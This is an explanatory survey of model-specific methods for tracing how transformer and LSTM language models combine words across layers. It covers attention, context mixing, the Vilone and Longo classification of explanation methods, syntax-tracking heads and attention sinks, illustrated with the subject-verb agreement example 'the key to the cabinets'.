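# Model-specific methods for explaining how neural networks relate words across layers

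## How a network combines words, and what it takes to see it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a score for every word that might come next. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer of a transformer combines information about different words, so a list of numbers that at first represents one word ends up containing information about several. Some explanation methods examine the network's internals to find out which words it combined, in which layer, and how that affected the final score. They are called model-specific because they need access to those internals and depend on the network's design.

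After "the key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", since the subject is the singular "key", but a network that relied on the nearest noun would favour "are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used Wikipedia sentences to build a large test of the choice between singular and plural verbs. They call a noun like "cabinets", which stands between the subject and verb and has the opposite number to the subject, an agreement attractor. Most of the test sentences are easy, often because the verb directly follows its subject. A baseline network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence still chose the right verb form about 95% of the time overall, but it was wrong in 46% of cases where the last noun before the verb was an attractor. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) use the same "key to the cabinets" fragment in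 *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. The fragment is useful for studying explanations because grammar determines the right answer in advance. The verb must agree with "key", so an explanation of a correct "is" that gives "key" no role is suspect, though a network may still reach the right verb in some other way.

### From words to vectors

A transformer reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary contains each of the fragment's five words whole, the fragment becomes five tokens. For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned in training. In pythia-1b, a small open model, each embedding has 2,048 numbers. The two occurrences of "the" start with the same embedding, which doesn't record word order, so the network needs position information from elsewhere. Vaswani and colleagues added a code for each token's position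 to its embedding. Current models more often build position into the comparison between tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other recent changes to the design.

From here on, the network holds one vector per position, and every layer updates all of them. The vector for one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states for each word can be pictured as a column above it, with one per layer. The column above "cabinets", the last word, matters most in this example because the network predicts the next word from the hidden state at the top of it.

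### Attention

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. (The key vector is unrelated to the word "key" in the example.) The head uses queries and keys only to compute matching scores, and the values contain the information that moves between positions.

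To update the position of "cabinets", a head takes the query from that position and forms its dot product with the key vector of each position in turn, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the length of these vectors. Then it applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides it by the total. This yields the attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head's result is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

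$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The square root is there to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes.

For example, suppose the scaled scores for "the", "key", "to", "the" and "cabinets" are 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 14.83. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.07, 0.50, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.18, so the value vector from "key" gets half of the weight in the average.

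In GPT-type models, each word can draw only on itself and the words before it. The network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so "cabinets" can draw on "key" but not the reverse. BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, has no such mask and mixes in both directions. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) illustrate this difference in *Explainability in Practice* with attention patterns from both kinds of model.

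Why several heads? A single head can produce only one average per position, and averaging blurs. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, as does pythia-1b. Each has its own matrices, so that one head can pick up the subject while another tracks the previous word. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rearrange the arithmetic in a way that many explanation methods rely on. One head adds to position $i$ the vector

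$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a single matrix that extracts the value and converts it back to full length. The formula keeps apart two quantities that are easy to confuse: how large a share position $j$ gets, and what vector arrives from there.

### The residual connection and the feed-forward part

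The output of the heads does not replace the old hidden state. The layer adds it to the old one, and the path that carries the old vector forward for this addition is the residual connection. A second component, the feed-forward part, then reads the sum and adds a vector of its own. Leaving out the rescaling steps that stabilise the numbers, one layer computes

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{heads}, \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

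The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, and multiplies the output by another matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the activations of its neurons. The feed-forward part treats every position separately, so it cannot fetch anything from "key", but it can rework what attention has already fetched. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) isolated eight neurons in the last two layers of pythia-1b. These neurons act on the subject's number after an attention head has delivered it to the final position. Three push towards the correct verb form, and five push against it.

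### Logits, and the choice between "is" and "are"

After the last layer the network multiplies the final hidden state above "cabinets" by an output matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) spells out, the product with the column for "is" gives the logit of "is", its raw score, and a softmax over all the logits turns them into probabilities. Plenty of other continuations compete for that probability: "was", "in", "that". Researchers who care about agreement therefore look at the difference between two logits, which leaves the competitors out. The softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, and the total cancels:

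$$\log\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}=\text{logit}(\text{is})-\text{logit}(\text{are})$$

Yao and colleagues measured this gap in pythia-1b on fragments such as "The guard near the doctors", using the verb pairs is/are, was/were and has/have. At the end of training, the gap averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct form, or odds of roughly 32 to 1. The model got both the singular and the plural version of a fragment right in 94.8% of cases. All its failures involved a second noun that differed in number from the subject, as "doctors" differs from "guard".

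Every component adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum, and so is the logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues break this difference into one term for each head, one for each feed-forward part and one for the embedding at the last position. The embedding of "key" has no term of its own. It directly affects only the prediction at its own position, as Jantsch and colleagues point out, and it can influence later predictions only through the layers in between. For "key" to raise the logit of "is", some head must carry its grammatical number to the last position.

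### Context mixing

This transfer is called context mixing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) defines as the incorporation of information from the context into a token's representation at each layer. The mixing builds up across layers. In the first layer, a head at "cabinets" and a head at "to" each give some weight to "key", so both positions now hold some information from "key". In the second layer, a head at "cabinets" gives weight to "to", and so receives more information from "key" indirectly, along with whatever "to" itself contributes. A dozen layers later, the hidden state above "cabinets" may contain more information about the subject of the sentence than about cabinets.

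Real networks show the same spread. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* that in Gemma 2B, a Google model, words between the subject and verb had picked up information from the subject by the middle layers. Each step may be modest, because the residual connection keeps the old vector in the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the size of what a position receives from other positions with the size of what it retains. In BERT-type models, the received share is well below half.

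This makes hidden states hard to label. A large attention weight on the position of "to" in layer twelve applies to all the information combined at that position by then, and the word "to" may be a small part of it.

An LSTM, the leading kind of language model before the transformer, combines words differently. It reads one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, as newer state space models also do in their own way. Each memory cell follows the rule $C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{C}_t$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ enters. Information about "key" can therefore reach the verb only if it survives every update in between, whereas attention links any two positions in one step. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues,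 2019) found that a network with 1,300 such cells, or units, kept long-distance grammatical number largely in two of them, one for singular subjects and one for plural. The singular unit stores the number at the subject, shuts its input gate while the network reads the attractor, and releases the number just before the verb. When that unit was switched off, accuracy on fragments like "the boy near the cars" fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance.

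### Inside access and outside access

An LSTM of this kind has no attention weights, so a method that reads them won't work on it. Such a method is model-specific, meaning that it needs a network's weights, activations or structure and so works only on certain kinds of network. Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo's classification of explanation methods distinguishes these from model-agnostic methods, which use only inputs and outputs and so work on any model.

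A model-agnostic test of the running example deletes "key", runs the network on "the to the cabinets", and records how far the probability of "is" falls. Ferrando and colleagues describe this drop as an estimate of a token's importance. Abnar and Zuidema use a variant they call blank-out, which replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word. The popular tools LIME and SHAP, which Mohammadi and colleagues class as model-agnostic, also score words by the effect of changes to the input. Because "the to the cabinets" is ungrammatical, the network may be reacting to the oddity of the input as much as to the loss of the subject. Replacing "key" with "keys" is cleaner because the phrase stays grammatical. But even a perfect test of this kind shows only that "key" matters, not in which layer or by what route it affects the prediction.

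The simplest model-specific counterpart to the deletion test is to run the intact fragment and save the attention weight from "cabinets" to "key" in every head. Pythia-1b has 16 layers of eight heads, so this gives 128 numbers, while the deletion test gave one. These weights show where the network could have moved information about "key", but not whether it did or whether the verb depended on it.

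### Four things a relation between two words can mean

Much confusion about these methods comes from the word "relation". Words such as "key" and "cabinets" can be related inside a network in four senses, and each sense requires a different procedure.

One position attends to another when some head gives it a large weight, which can be read directly from the attention weights. But a large weight is weak evidence of influence, as Timkey and Linzen (2026) showed in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* They studied four heads in the small version of GPT-2 that reliably attend from a verb to its subject. They gave the model fragments such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of a next word that suits the woman ("amused") and one that suits the window ("dusty"). On their scale, 1 means that the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 as if the window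 were. The unmodified model averaged 0.94. When they forced all four heads to attend only to "window", the average fell to 0.72, still much closer to 1 than to 0. The experiment tested the word after the verb, so it does not settle what determines the choice between "is" and "are", but it shows that heads can track a grammatical relation without controlling how the model uses it.

A word's vector may also contribute to another's. The contribution is the vector $a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$, so a large attention weight adds little if the vector it multiplies is short. One can measure this contribution, or blank out the value from "key" and see how far the hidden state above "cabinets" moves. Attention maps can mislead here too. The head that matters most for agreement in Gemma 2B spreads its attention broadly over the context, so its map reveals little about what it does. Yet Ferrando and Costa-jussà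 found that its output at the last position separates singular from plural subjects along a single direction. They also found that adding or subtracting this direction, taken from English sentences, flipped the number of the verb the model predicted in Spanish sentences.

One word can influence another through a third position, as when "to" picks up the number of "key" and "cabinets" picks it up from "to". No single weight or vector shows this, so the analyst has to follow information through several layers, or alter one link and measure the change in the logit difference. Yao and colleagues took the second approach, using pairs of fragments that differ only in the number of the subject. They swapped what the main agreement head reads, one position at a time. By the end of training, the swap at the preposition had about half the effect of the swap at the subject. A preposition has no number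 of its own, so the signal at that position must have come from the subject.

Finally, a grammatical link may be decodable from two hidden states. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, on many sentences with known grammar. They then test whether it can predict from the hidden states at "key" and "cabinets" that the second noun belongs to a phrase describing the first. The probe requires hidden states and grammatical labels, but not the logits. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the network may or may not use it to choose "is".

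## The Vilone and Longo classification, and how to place a method in it

The four senses of "relation" require different kinds of access to a network, so anyone choosing a method needs to know what it requires and what it returns. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) is a systematic review that aims to organise the whole field of explanation methods by such questions. It ranges from a 1975 medical expert system to image-classifying networks, and only a small part of it concerns networks that process text.

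### The search and the four categories

Vilone and Longo, both at Technological University Dublin, searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning". The searches returned several thousand results, of which only the first ten pages looked relevant, and yielded almost 200 peer-reviewed publications. The researchers then selected a hundred more articles from the bibliographies of those papers, and kept checking the bibliographies of newly found articles until they found nothing new. In all, they considered about 350 articles. They excluded technical reports without peer review, as well as techniques that can help people understand a model but were not designed for explanation, such as tools for plotting data.

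The search terms matter for a reader interested in language models because researchers who study how networks handle grammar often don't describe their work as explainable AI. For example, the title of Lakretz and colleagues' paper on number units contains none of the three search phrases. A search like this one may find such work only through other papers' bibliographies.

Vilone and Longo sort the articles into four top-level categories: earlier reviews, notions of explainability, new methods, and evaluations of methods. An article can appear in more than one. New methods are by far the largest category, with more than 200 articles, and their classification of methods applies to these.

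### Five criteria and a split

The classification describes each method by five criteria. One is stage, which is when explanation is introduced. Ante-hoc methods build explainability into a model's design and training, while post-hoc methods use an external tool to explain a trained model without changing it. RELEXNET, a text classifier in the review, is ante-hoc. It is a recurrent network (one that reads word by word, as an LSTM does) that takes its input from a lexicon, a list of words weighted by how strongly each is associated with a class. Saving the attention weights of pythia-1b is post-hoc because it doesn't change the trained model.

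An explanation's scope is local if it covers a single output, such as the preference for "is" after "the key to the cabinets", and global if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how it handles agreement in general. Some methods offer both, and the review's tables mark them as such.

The remaining criteria are problem type, input data and output format. Problem type is either classification, which means predicting a category, or regression, which means predicting a number. Choosing the next word from a fixed vocabulary counts as classification. Input data can be numbers or categories, pictures, text or time series. Output format is the form of the explanation, which can be numbers, rules, text, visuals or a mixture. Input data and output format are easy to confuse because both include text. For example, if a sentence explains why a model classified a photograph as showing a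 blackbird, the input is a picture and the output format is text. A heat-map over the words of a film review is visual output for a model that takes text as input.

Vilone and Longo divide post-hoc methods into model-agnostic ones, which don't use a model's internals and so work on any black box, and model-specific ones. Their example of a model-specific method is interpreting the weights of a linear regression, which makes sense only for that kind of model.

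Vilone and Longo do not split ante-hoc methods in the same way because they conclude that almost all of them are intrinsically model-specific. To make a model transparent from the start, a designer has to alter its structure or training, and those alterations belong to that kind of model. For example, the lexicon input of RELEXNET is part of a recurrent network, and a designer cannot add it to a model that someone else has already trained.

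### What the 2021 article changed

*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) is a journal version of the 2020 review that covers only the methods. It draws on about 170 papers from the search and some 50 from bibliographies, and it includes newer methods, a few of them from 2021. The main change is the order. The 2020 review first separates model-agnostic from model-specific methods, while the article has one section each for numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed explanations, and sorts by type of model within each section. The reason for this order is that someone who has to explain a model often knows what the audience can use before knowing which method to pick. For example, a developer may want rules, while a layperson may want a picture or a sentence.

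Vilone and Longo present output format as a new dimension that no published survey had considered. Their own 2020 review, which they cite when they introduce the dimension, had already used it, so it is new only compared with other people's surveys.

The article also makes a smaller change that is more useful for text, grouping many of the visual methods by network design so that a reader can find those for recurrent networks together. It also drops the word "almost" and calls all ante-hoc methods model-specific. The labels need some care because the article's prose describes two methods that build logical rules into a network, Iterative Rule Knowledge Distillation and Symbolic Logic Integration, as ante-hoc, but its table lists both as post-hoc.

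### The methods for text

In the 2020 review, seven post-hoc methods for explaining neural networks that process text are relevant to how words combine. An eighth, Probe, belongs with them because of how later researchers used it, although Vilone and Longo list its input as images. They label all eight methods "classification".

| Method | Scope | Output format | Does it show relations between words or states? |
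|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | Global and local | Visual | Yes, between states over time |
| Seq2seq-Vis | Local | Visual | Yes, between a sentence and its translation |
| Cell Activation Values | Global and local | Visual | Indirectly |
| Compositionality | Local | Visual | No |
| Relevance propagation for LSTMs | Local | Visual | No |
| Word Importance Scores | Global | Rules | Only within short phrases |
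| Rationales | Local | Textual | No |
| Probe | Global | Numerical | No |

LSTMVis comes closest to showing how a network relates words. As Vilone and Longo describe it, a user marks a stretch of text, and the tool selects matching parts of the network's hidden states and draws each as a line across the time steps. It then looks for similar patterns elsewhere in the dataset. If a user marked "key to the cabinets" while examining the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the unit for singular subjects should appear as a line that rises at "key" and stays high through "cabinets". The matching passages might be other phrases with singular subjects. The user would have to interpret the pattern unaided, because LSTMVis doesn't measure whether the verb depends on it.

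Seq2seq-Vis does similar work for translation networks. A user can follow a sentence through each stage of the translation and look for the stage where an error arose. The user can also try out counterfactual scenarios, changing something and watching the result, so the tool can be used to test influence as well as to view the translation.

Cell Activation Values highlights sequences of characters according to the activity of a cell in an LSTM that reads one character at a time. It is used to study long-range dependencies. If a cell stays active over a long stretch, it may be tracking something that began where the activity began. This suggests a relation between two places in the text, but the reader has to guess what the relation is.

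The other text methods mostly score or select words. Compositionality outputs a salience value for each word, although its name refers to how the meaning of a sentence builds up from its parts. In "I hate the movie because the plot is boring", "hate" and "boring" stand out, but the output does not connect "boring" with "plot".

Relevance propagation for LSTMs passes the output score back through the network to the input words. An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, so the method needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of each product. It assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The calculation runs through the links between states, but the user sees only one score per word.

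Rationales selects pieces of the input that lead to the same prediction as the whole text. One component tags every word as in or out, and another predicts a class from the words that remain. Word Importance Scores goes a little further by looking for phrases of one to five words that consistently matter to an LSTM's output. It then checks these phrases by using them to build a rule-based classifier that approximates the LSTM. A phrase can group several words, but they must be adjacent, and five words are too few to include both a subject and its verb when a long clause separates them.

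Finally, Probe is a linear classifier that Alain and Bengio fitted to the features in each layer of a network to predict the network's original classes. In that form, it doesn't relate words to each other. Later, researchers studying grammar kept the technique but changed what the classifier predicts.

Neither the review nor the 2021 article contains a method made for transformers. Attention appears mainly in models that deal with pictures, such as one that writes captions and highlights the part of the photograph that goes with each word. The closest thing to a measure of context mixing is in the review's chapter on evaluation, so a reader who looked only through the tables of methods would miss it. There, Vilone and Longo report that Ding and colleagues used relevance propagation to compute how much the surrounding words contribute to any chosen hidden state in an attention-based translation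 network, which is the kind of relation between words and states that matters here.

### Placing attention rollout

The scheme can still be used to classify methods missing from its inventory. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is a good example to practise on. It multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, accounting for the residual connection, to estimate how much of each input token reaches each position.

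The first step in placing a method is to identify its stage. Rollout is post-hoc because it analyzes a trained transformer without changing it. The classification then divides post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. Rollout is model-specific because it needs the attention weights from every layer, which an online service that returns only text doesn't provide.

The scope is local, because the weights come from one run on one sentence. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) counts a method as global only if it fits parameters to a sample of data, as a probe does, and lists rollout as local. Averaging the results over a thousand sentences fits no parameters, so it would not make the method global under this rule.

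Problem type fits rollout awkwardly. Predicting the next word is classification, so rollout gets that label, but it stops before the output matrix and would give the same numbers for a network that predicted house prices from the same hidden states. The input here is text, although any sequence of tokens would do. The output is a table of numbers, one for each pair of an input token and a position. Vilone and Longo class relevance propagation as visual rather than numerical because people usually view its scores as heat-maps, and by that precedent rollout is visual too.

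The full label reads: post-hoc, model-specific, local, classification, text, visual. Compositionality, Seq2seq-Vis and relevance propagation for LSTMs have exactly the same one.

Yet these methods measure different things. Relevance propagation starts from a chosen output, so an analyst can compute scores for the logit of "is" and then for the logit of "are", and the two sets may differ. Rollout does not use a chosen output, so the share of "key" at the last position is the same whichever verb the analyst has in mind. Rollout also gives the share of "key" at every position in the sentence, including "to", whereas relevance propagation for LSTMs gives a single score for "key".

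Two further questions would separate them. Does the method return scores for words or links between positions, and does its calculation run forward or backward through the network? Søgaard's own taxonomy helps with the second question. It keeps the distinction between local and global methods and adds one between forward methods, which use the network's ordinary pass from input to output, and backward methods, which send gradients or relevance scores from output to input. Rollout is a local forward method, and relevance propagation is a local backward one.

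### Where the labels fail

The label "model-specific" matters most to someone planning an analysis, because it indicates whether the analyst needs the network's internals. Vilone and Longo do not apply it consistently. They list Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, the general method behind the LSTM version, among the model-agnostic methods. They also explain that the method assumes a classifier that breaks down into layers of computation, and that it traces contributions back layer by layer. The method therefore depends on the model's structure, so by their own definition it is not model-agnostic.

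The review classes relevance propagation as model-agnostic because the method is unusually versatile, and it cites studies that applied the method to support vector machines and other classifiers that are not deep networks. But a method can suit many kinds of model and still require access to the inside of each. The definition wrongly assumes that working on every model and ignoring the internals always occur together. In the 2021 article, Vilone and Longo no longer use the word "model-agnostic" when they describe the method's origin, but they leave the method in the model-agnostic section and the version for LSTMs is in the model-specific one.

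The opposite mistake also occurs. Occlusion covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the probability of the original answer changes. This requires only inputs and outputs, much like deleting "key" from the running example, yet Vilone and Longo list Occlusion among the methods specific to neural networks. They also discuss a family of rule-extraction techniques, which they call pedagogical, under the model-specific heading, even though they define these techniques as treating the network as a black box and not analysing its weights. "Model-specific" seems to mean sometimes that a method needs the network's internals and sometimes only that its inventors tried it on neural networks.

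Explanation Graph, a method by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, compares a model's outputs for a sentence with its outputs for slightly altered versions, and infers which input words the output words depend on. The result is a graph with words as nodes and dependencies as edges. If changes to "key" tended to change the verb, an edge would run from "key" to "is". Vilone and Longo correctly class the method as model-agnostic, even though it shows relations between words. A graph of words is therefore not evidence that a method examined the network's internals. The edges here join input words to output words, and don't show whether the network combined "key" and "cabinets" in a hidden state, or in which layer.

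The safest way to classify methods that follow words through layers is by the definition, not the heading. A method is model-specific if it needs the model's internals, even if it suits many kinds of model. Relevance propagation clearly meets this definition.

### What critics say about such schemes

Other taxonomies share these difficulties. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some papers sort methods by how they work, and some by what they produce. Others, including Vilone and Longo's, describe each method along several separate dimensions, which Speith calls the conceptual approach. The rest combine these three approaches.

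Speith has three general complaints. First, the category names are misleading. "Explanation by simplification", for example, usually means building a simpler stand-in for the model, but a newcomer might think it means simplifying the model itself. Second, there is no agreement on which categories matter, and one of the eleven papers proposes more than 30 dimensions. Third, different authors put the same method in different categories. Two of the surveys separate two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, by whether they perturb the input, but classify both in opposite ways.

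Søgaard examined ten taxonomies, not including Vilone and Longo's, and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, and the surveys gave four of them conflicting labels.

Several of Søgaard's objections also apply to Vilone and Longo's classification. What counts as model-specific depends on which models exist, so a method that works on every network in use today would become model-specific as soon as somebody built a network it didn't suit. "Post-hoc" is ambiguous. For a local method it means after the model has produced an output, and for a global method it means after training. Neither "ante-hoc" nor "post-hoc" clearly fits Søgaard's example of a probe trained alongside the model during its last round of training.

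Vilone and Longo separate model-agnostic from model-specific methods only within the post-hoc branch. This avoids a flaw in Molnar's scheme, which Søgaard criticises. Molnar treats stage and model-specificity as independent dimensions, but every model-agnostic method is post-hoc, so one combination of labels can never occur.

The two critics disagree about output format. Speith credits Vilone and Longo with drawing attention to it and includes it in a combined taxonomy, because the people who receive an explanation differ in what they can use. Numbers may suit an expert but not a layperson, and text takes time to read. Søgaard would leave it out, because the form of an explanation is independent of the method, and one method can often produce several forms. Both have a point, since they have different users in mind. Format may matter most to somebody designing a screen for doctors, but it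 hardly matters to somebody who wants to know whether "key" reached the last position. Rollout, for example, produces a table that can be shown as numbers or coloured in as an image.

Speith thinks the conceptual approach is probably the best for getting an overview of the field, and anyone can add a dimension to it without rebuilding the rest. Vilone and Longo's tables are also explicit enough for a reader to catch the errors in them, unlike a survey that only discusses methods in prose.

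### Virgil, a catalogue for transformers

Besides a combined taxonomy, Speith proposed a database of methods and a decision tree to help people choose among them. *Virgil* (Ciaperoni, Kutluk and colleagues, 2026) is close to such a database for transformer language models. It is a web application with 43 cards, each describing one explanation tool.

A card records whether the tool is for classifying or generating text, whether its scope is local or global, and how much expertise a user needs to understand the result. It has two separate entries instead of a single choice between model-agnostic and model-specific. The first records whether the tool needs access to the network's internals (white-box) or not (black-box). The second records the type of transformer the tool supports: encoder-only like BERT, decoder-only like GPT, or encoder-decoder, which reads one text and writes another. This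 avoids the problem with relevance propagation, because a card can record both that a tool needs the internals and that it works on several designs.

Users can filter the cards or describe what they want in ordinary language, and they can run some of the tools on their own sentences and compare the results side by side. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' example, a user wants to know which tokens drive the classification of a film review. Filtering for text classification, encoder-only models, white-box access and local scope leaves 16 tools. The user tries one, finds its scores unstable across similar inputs, and switches to Integrated Gradients, which more clearly picks out "good" in "The movie was good". When the developers surveyed ten researchers, 80% agreed that the system was intuitive and 70% that the descriptions were clear and useful. The sample was small and sympathetic, as the developers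 largely acknowledge.

Virgil's filters cover a tool's requirements better than the older scheme does, but they do not separate tools that score words from tools that link them. Someone who wants to know how information from "key" reached the position of "cabinets" would have to put that in the free-text query or read through the cards.

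## Reading attention weights layer by layer

The attention weights are the obvious place to look for a link between "key" and "cabinets". They are easy to save but harder to interpret, and researchers have argued since 2019 about how much they explain.

### From a sentence to a set of maps

Saving every attention weight for "the key to the cabinets" gives a five-by-five table for each of pythia-1b's 128 heads. The row for "cabinets" shows how its attention is divided among the five tokens, so the second entry is the weight on "key". In a GPT-type model, everything to the right of the diagonal is zero, so the top row always shows the first token giving all its attention to itself.

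People usually view attention weights as diagrams rather than tables of numbers. BertViz, a visualisation tool by Jesse Vig, shows the sentence in two parallel columns and draws a line between words for each weight, with darker lines for larger weights. Users can view all the attention heads at once or one at a time. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that such displays can mislead, for instance by highlighting "the" in a film review and playing down "hate".

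According to *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), analysts usually next pick out the heaviest links, treat each one as a possible relation between two words, and compare these relations with the ones a linguist would expect. Some also average the maps over heads or layers, although an average does not follow information from one layer to the next. Checking one sentence by eye proves little because, with 128 maps to choose from, some head will probably connect almost any pair of words. The comparison therefore needs many sentences and a score.

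### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues compared BERT's attention heads with dependency parses of Wall Street Journal sentences. A dependency parse links each word to the word that governs it, such as an article to its noun or an object to its verb. For each head and word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight, excluding BERT's special tokens, as the head's prediction. They then counted how often these predictions matched the parse, testing every head in both directions, from the governed word to the governing word and the reverse.

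A parse uses whole words, but BERT splits about 8% of the words in this data into pieces. If BERT splits "cabinets" into "cabinet" and "s", Clark and colleagues add the two pieces' weights for attention to the word and average them for attention from the word. The attention weights from each word then still sum to 1.

Some relations are easy to guess from word order alone. For example, an article often comes directly before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the distance that works best for each relation. The examples below come from the sentence "the key to the steel cabinets opens doors".

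| Relation | Example | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to noun | "the" to "key" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object to verb | "doors" to "opens" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | "to" to "cabinets" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to verb | "key" to "opens" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "steel" to "cabinets" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

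The heads for articles, objects and prepositions are the main discoveries, because BERT learned from text without any grammatical labels, though no single head handles grammar as a whole. The 70.4% accuracy in the "steel" row is little evidence of a head for compound nouns, since the baseline of always picking the next word scores 70.2%. Each figure is the best of 144 heads, so luck may account for some small leads over the baseline, but not for gaps of more than 40 points.

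Many heads follow simpler patterns. Four of them put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word got more than about 10%. One head was fairly good at the harder task of linking a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two phrases and 69% for a small set of hand-written rules.

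These results describe one network from 2018, and some of them could not occur in the same form in a GPT-type model. Such a model masks later words, so "key" cannot attend forward to "opens". Attention that links the two has to run from the verb back to the subject, as it does in the four GPT-2 heads that Timkey and Linzen studied.

The choice between "is" and "are" raises a further difficulty. The verb isn't in the text yet, so the link that matters runs from "cabinets" to "key". No parse links those two words directly, because "cabinets" depends on "to", and "to" depends on "key". A head that carried the subject's number straight to the last position would count as wrong in a comparison with the parse, even though it would be doing what the prediction requires.

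### Attention sinks

In many attention maps, the largest weight by far goes to a token with hardly any meaning. BERT's input format puts a separator token after each passage, and Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so the two together would get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

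In GPT-type models, the first token usually has this role. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran a typical prompt through the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and found that almost 80% of the attention went to the first token. Sinks are stronger in larger models. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 46% of heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the largest.

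The softmax explains much of this, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no word is relevant to the head's function. The head can still add almost nothing to the hidden state by giving nearly all the weight to a position whose value vector is very short. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to that token, which has the longest value vector. Otherwise, it attends to the first token, which has the shortest.

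Clark and colleagues had reached a similar view of BERT. In the head that links objects to verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. The researchers also calculated gradients, which measure how strongly an output reacts to a small change, and found that from layer 5 on, changing the weight on separators would hardly affect the output. Separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. If they were collecting a summary of the passage for other heads to read, a possibility the researchers considered, they should have attended broadly to the passage.

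*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's large share of attention to the mask. Every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself, so no other word changes it. Which word comes first hardly matters. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, using 300 short pieces of English, mathematics and code. In the layers with strong sinks, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. The figure stayed at 56% when the researchers erased the first token's embedding but kept its position code, and fell to 2% when they kept the token but gave it the position code of the second place.

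The sink in GPT-2 depends partly on a constant vector that the model adds to every query. Many other models have sinks without this constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce the same pattern in different ways. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes another way, found in Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block gives the first token, and sometimes full stops and line breaks, enormous values in a few places of the hidden state. The rescaling before each attention step then turns all these tokens into nearly the same vector, which many heads learn to match. When Sun and colleagues trained models with a different form of rescaling, the enormous values almost disappeared, but sinks were nearly as common as before.

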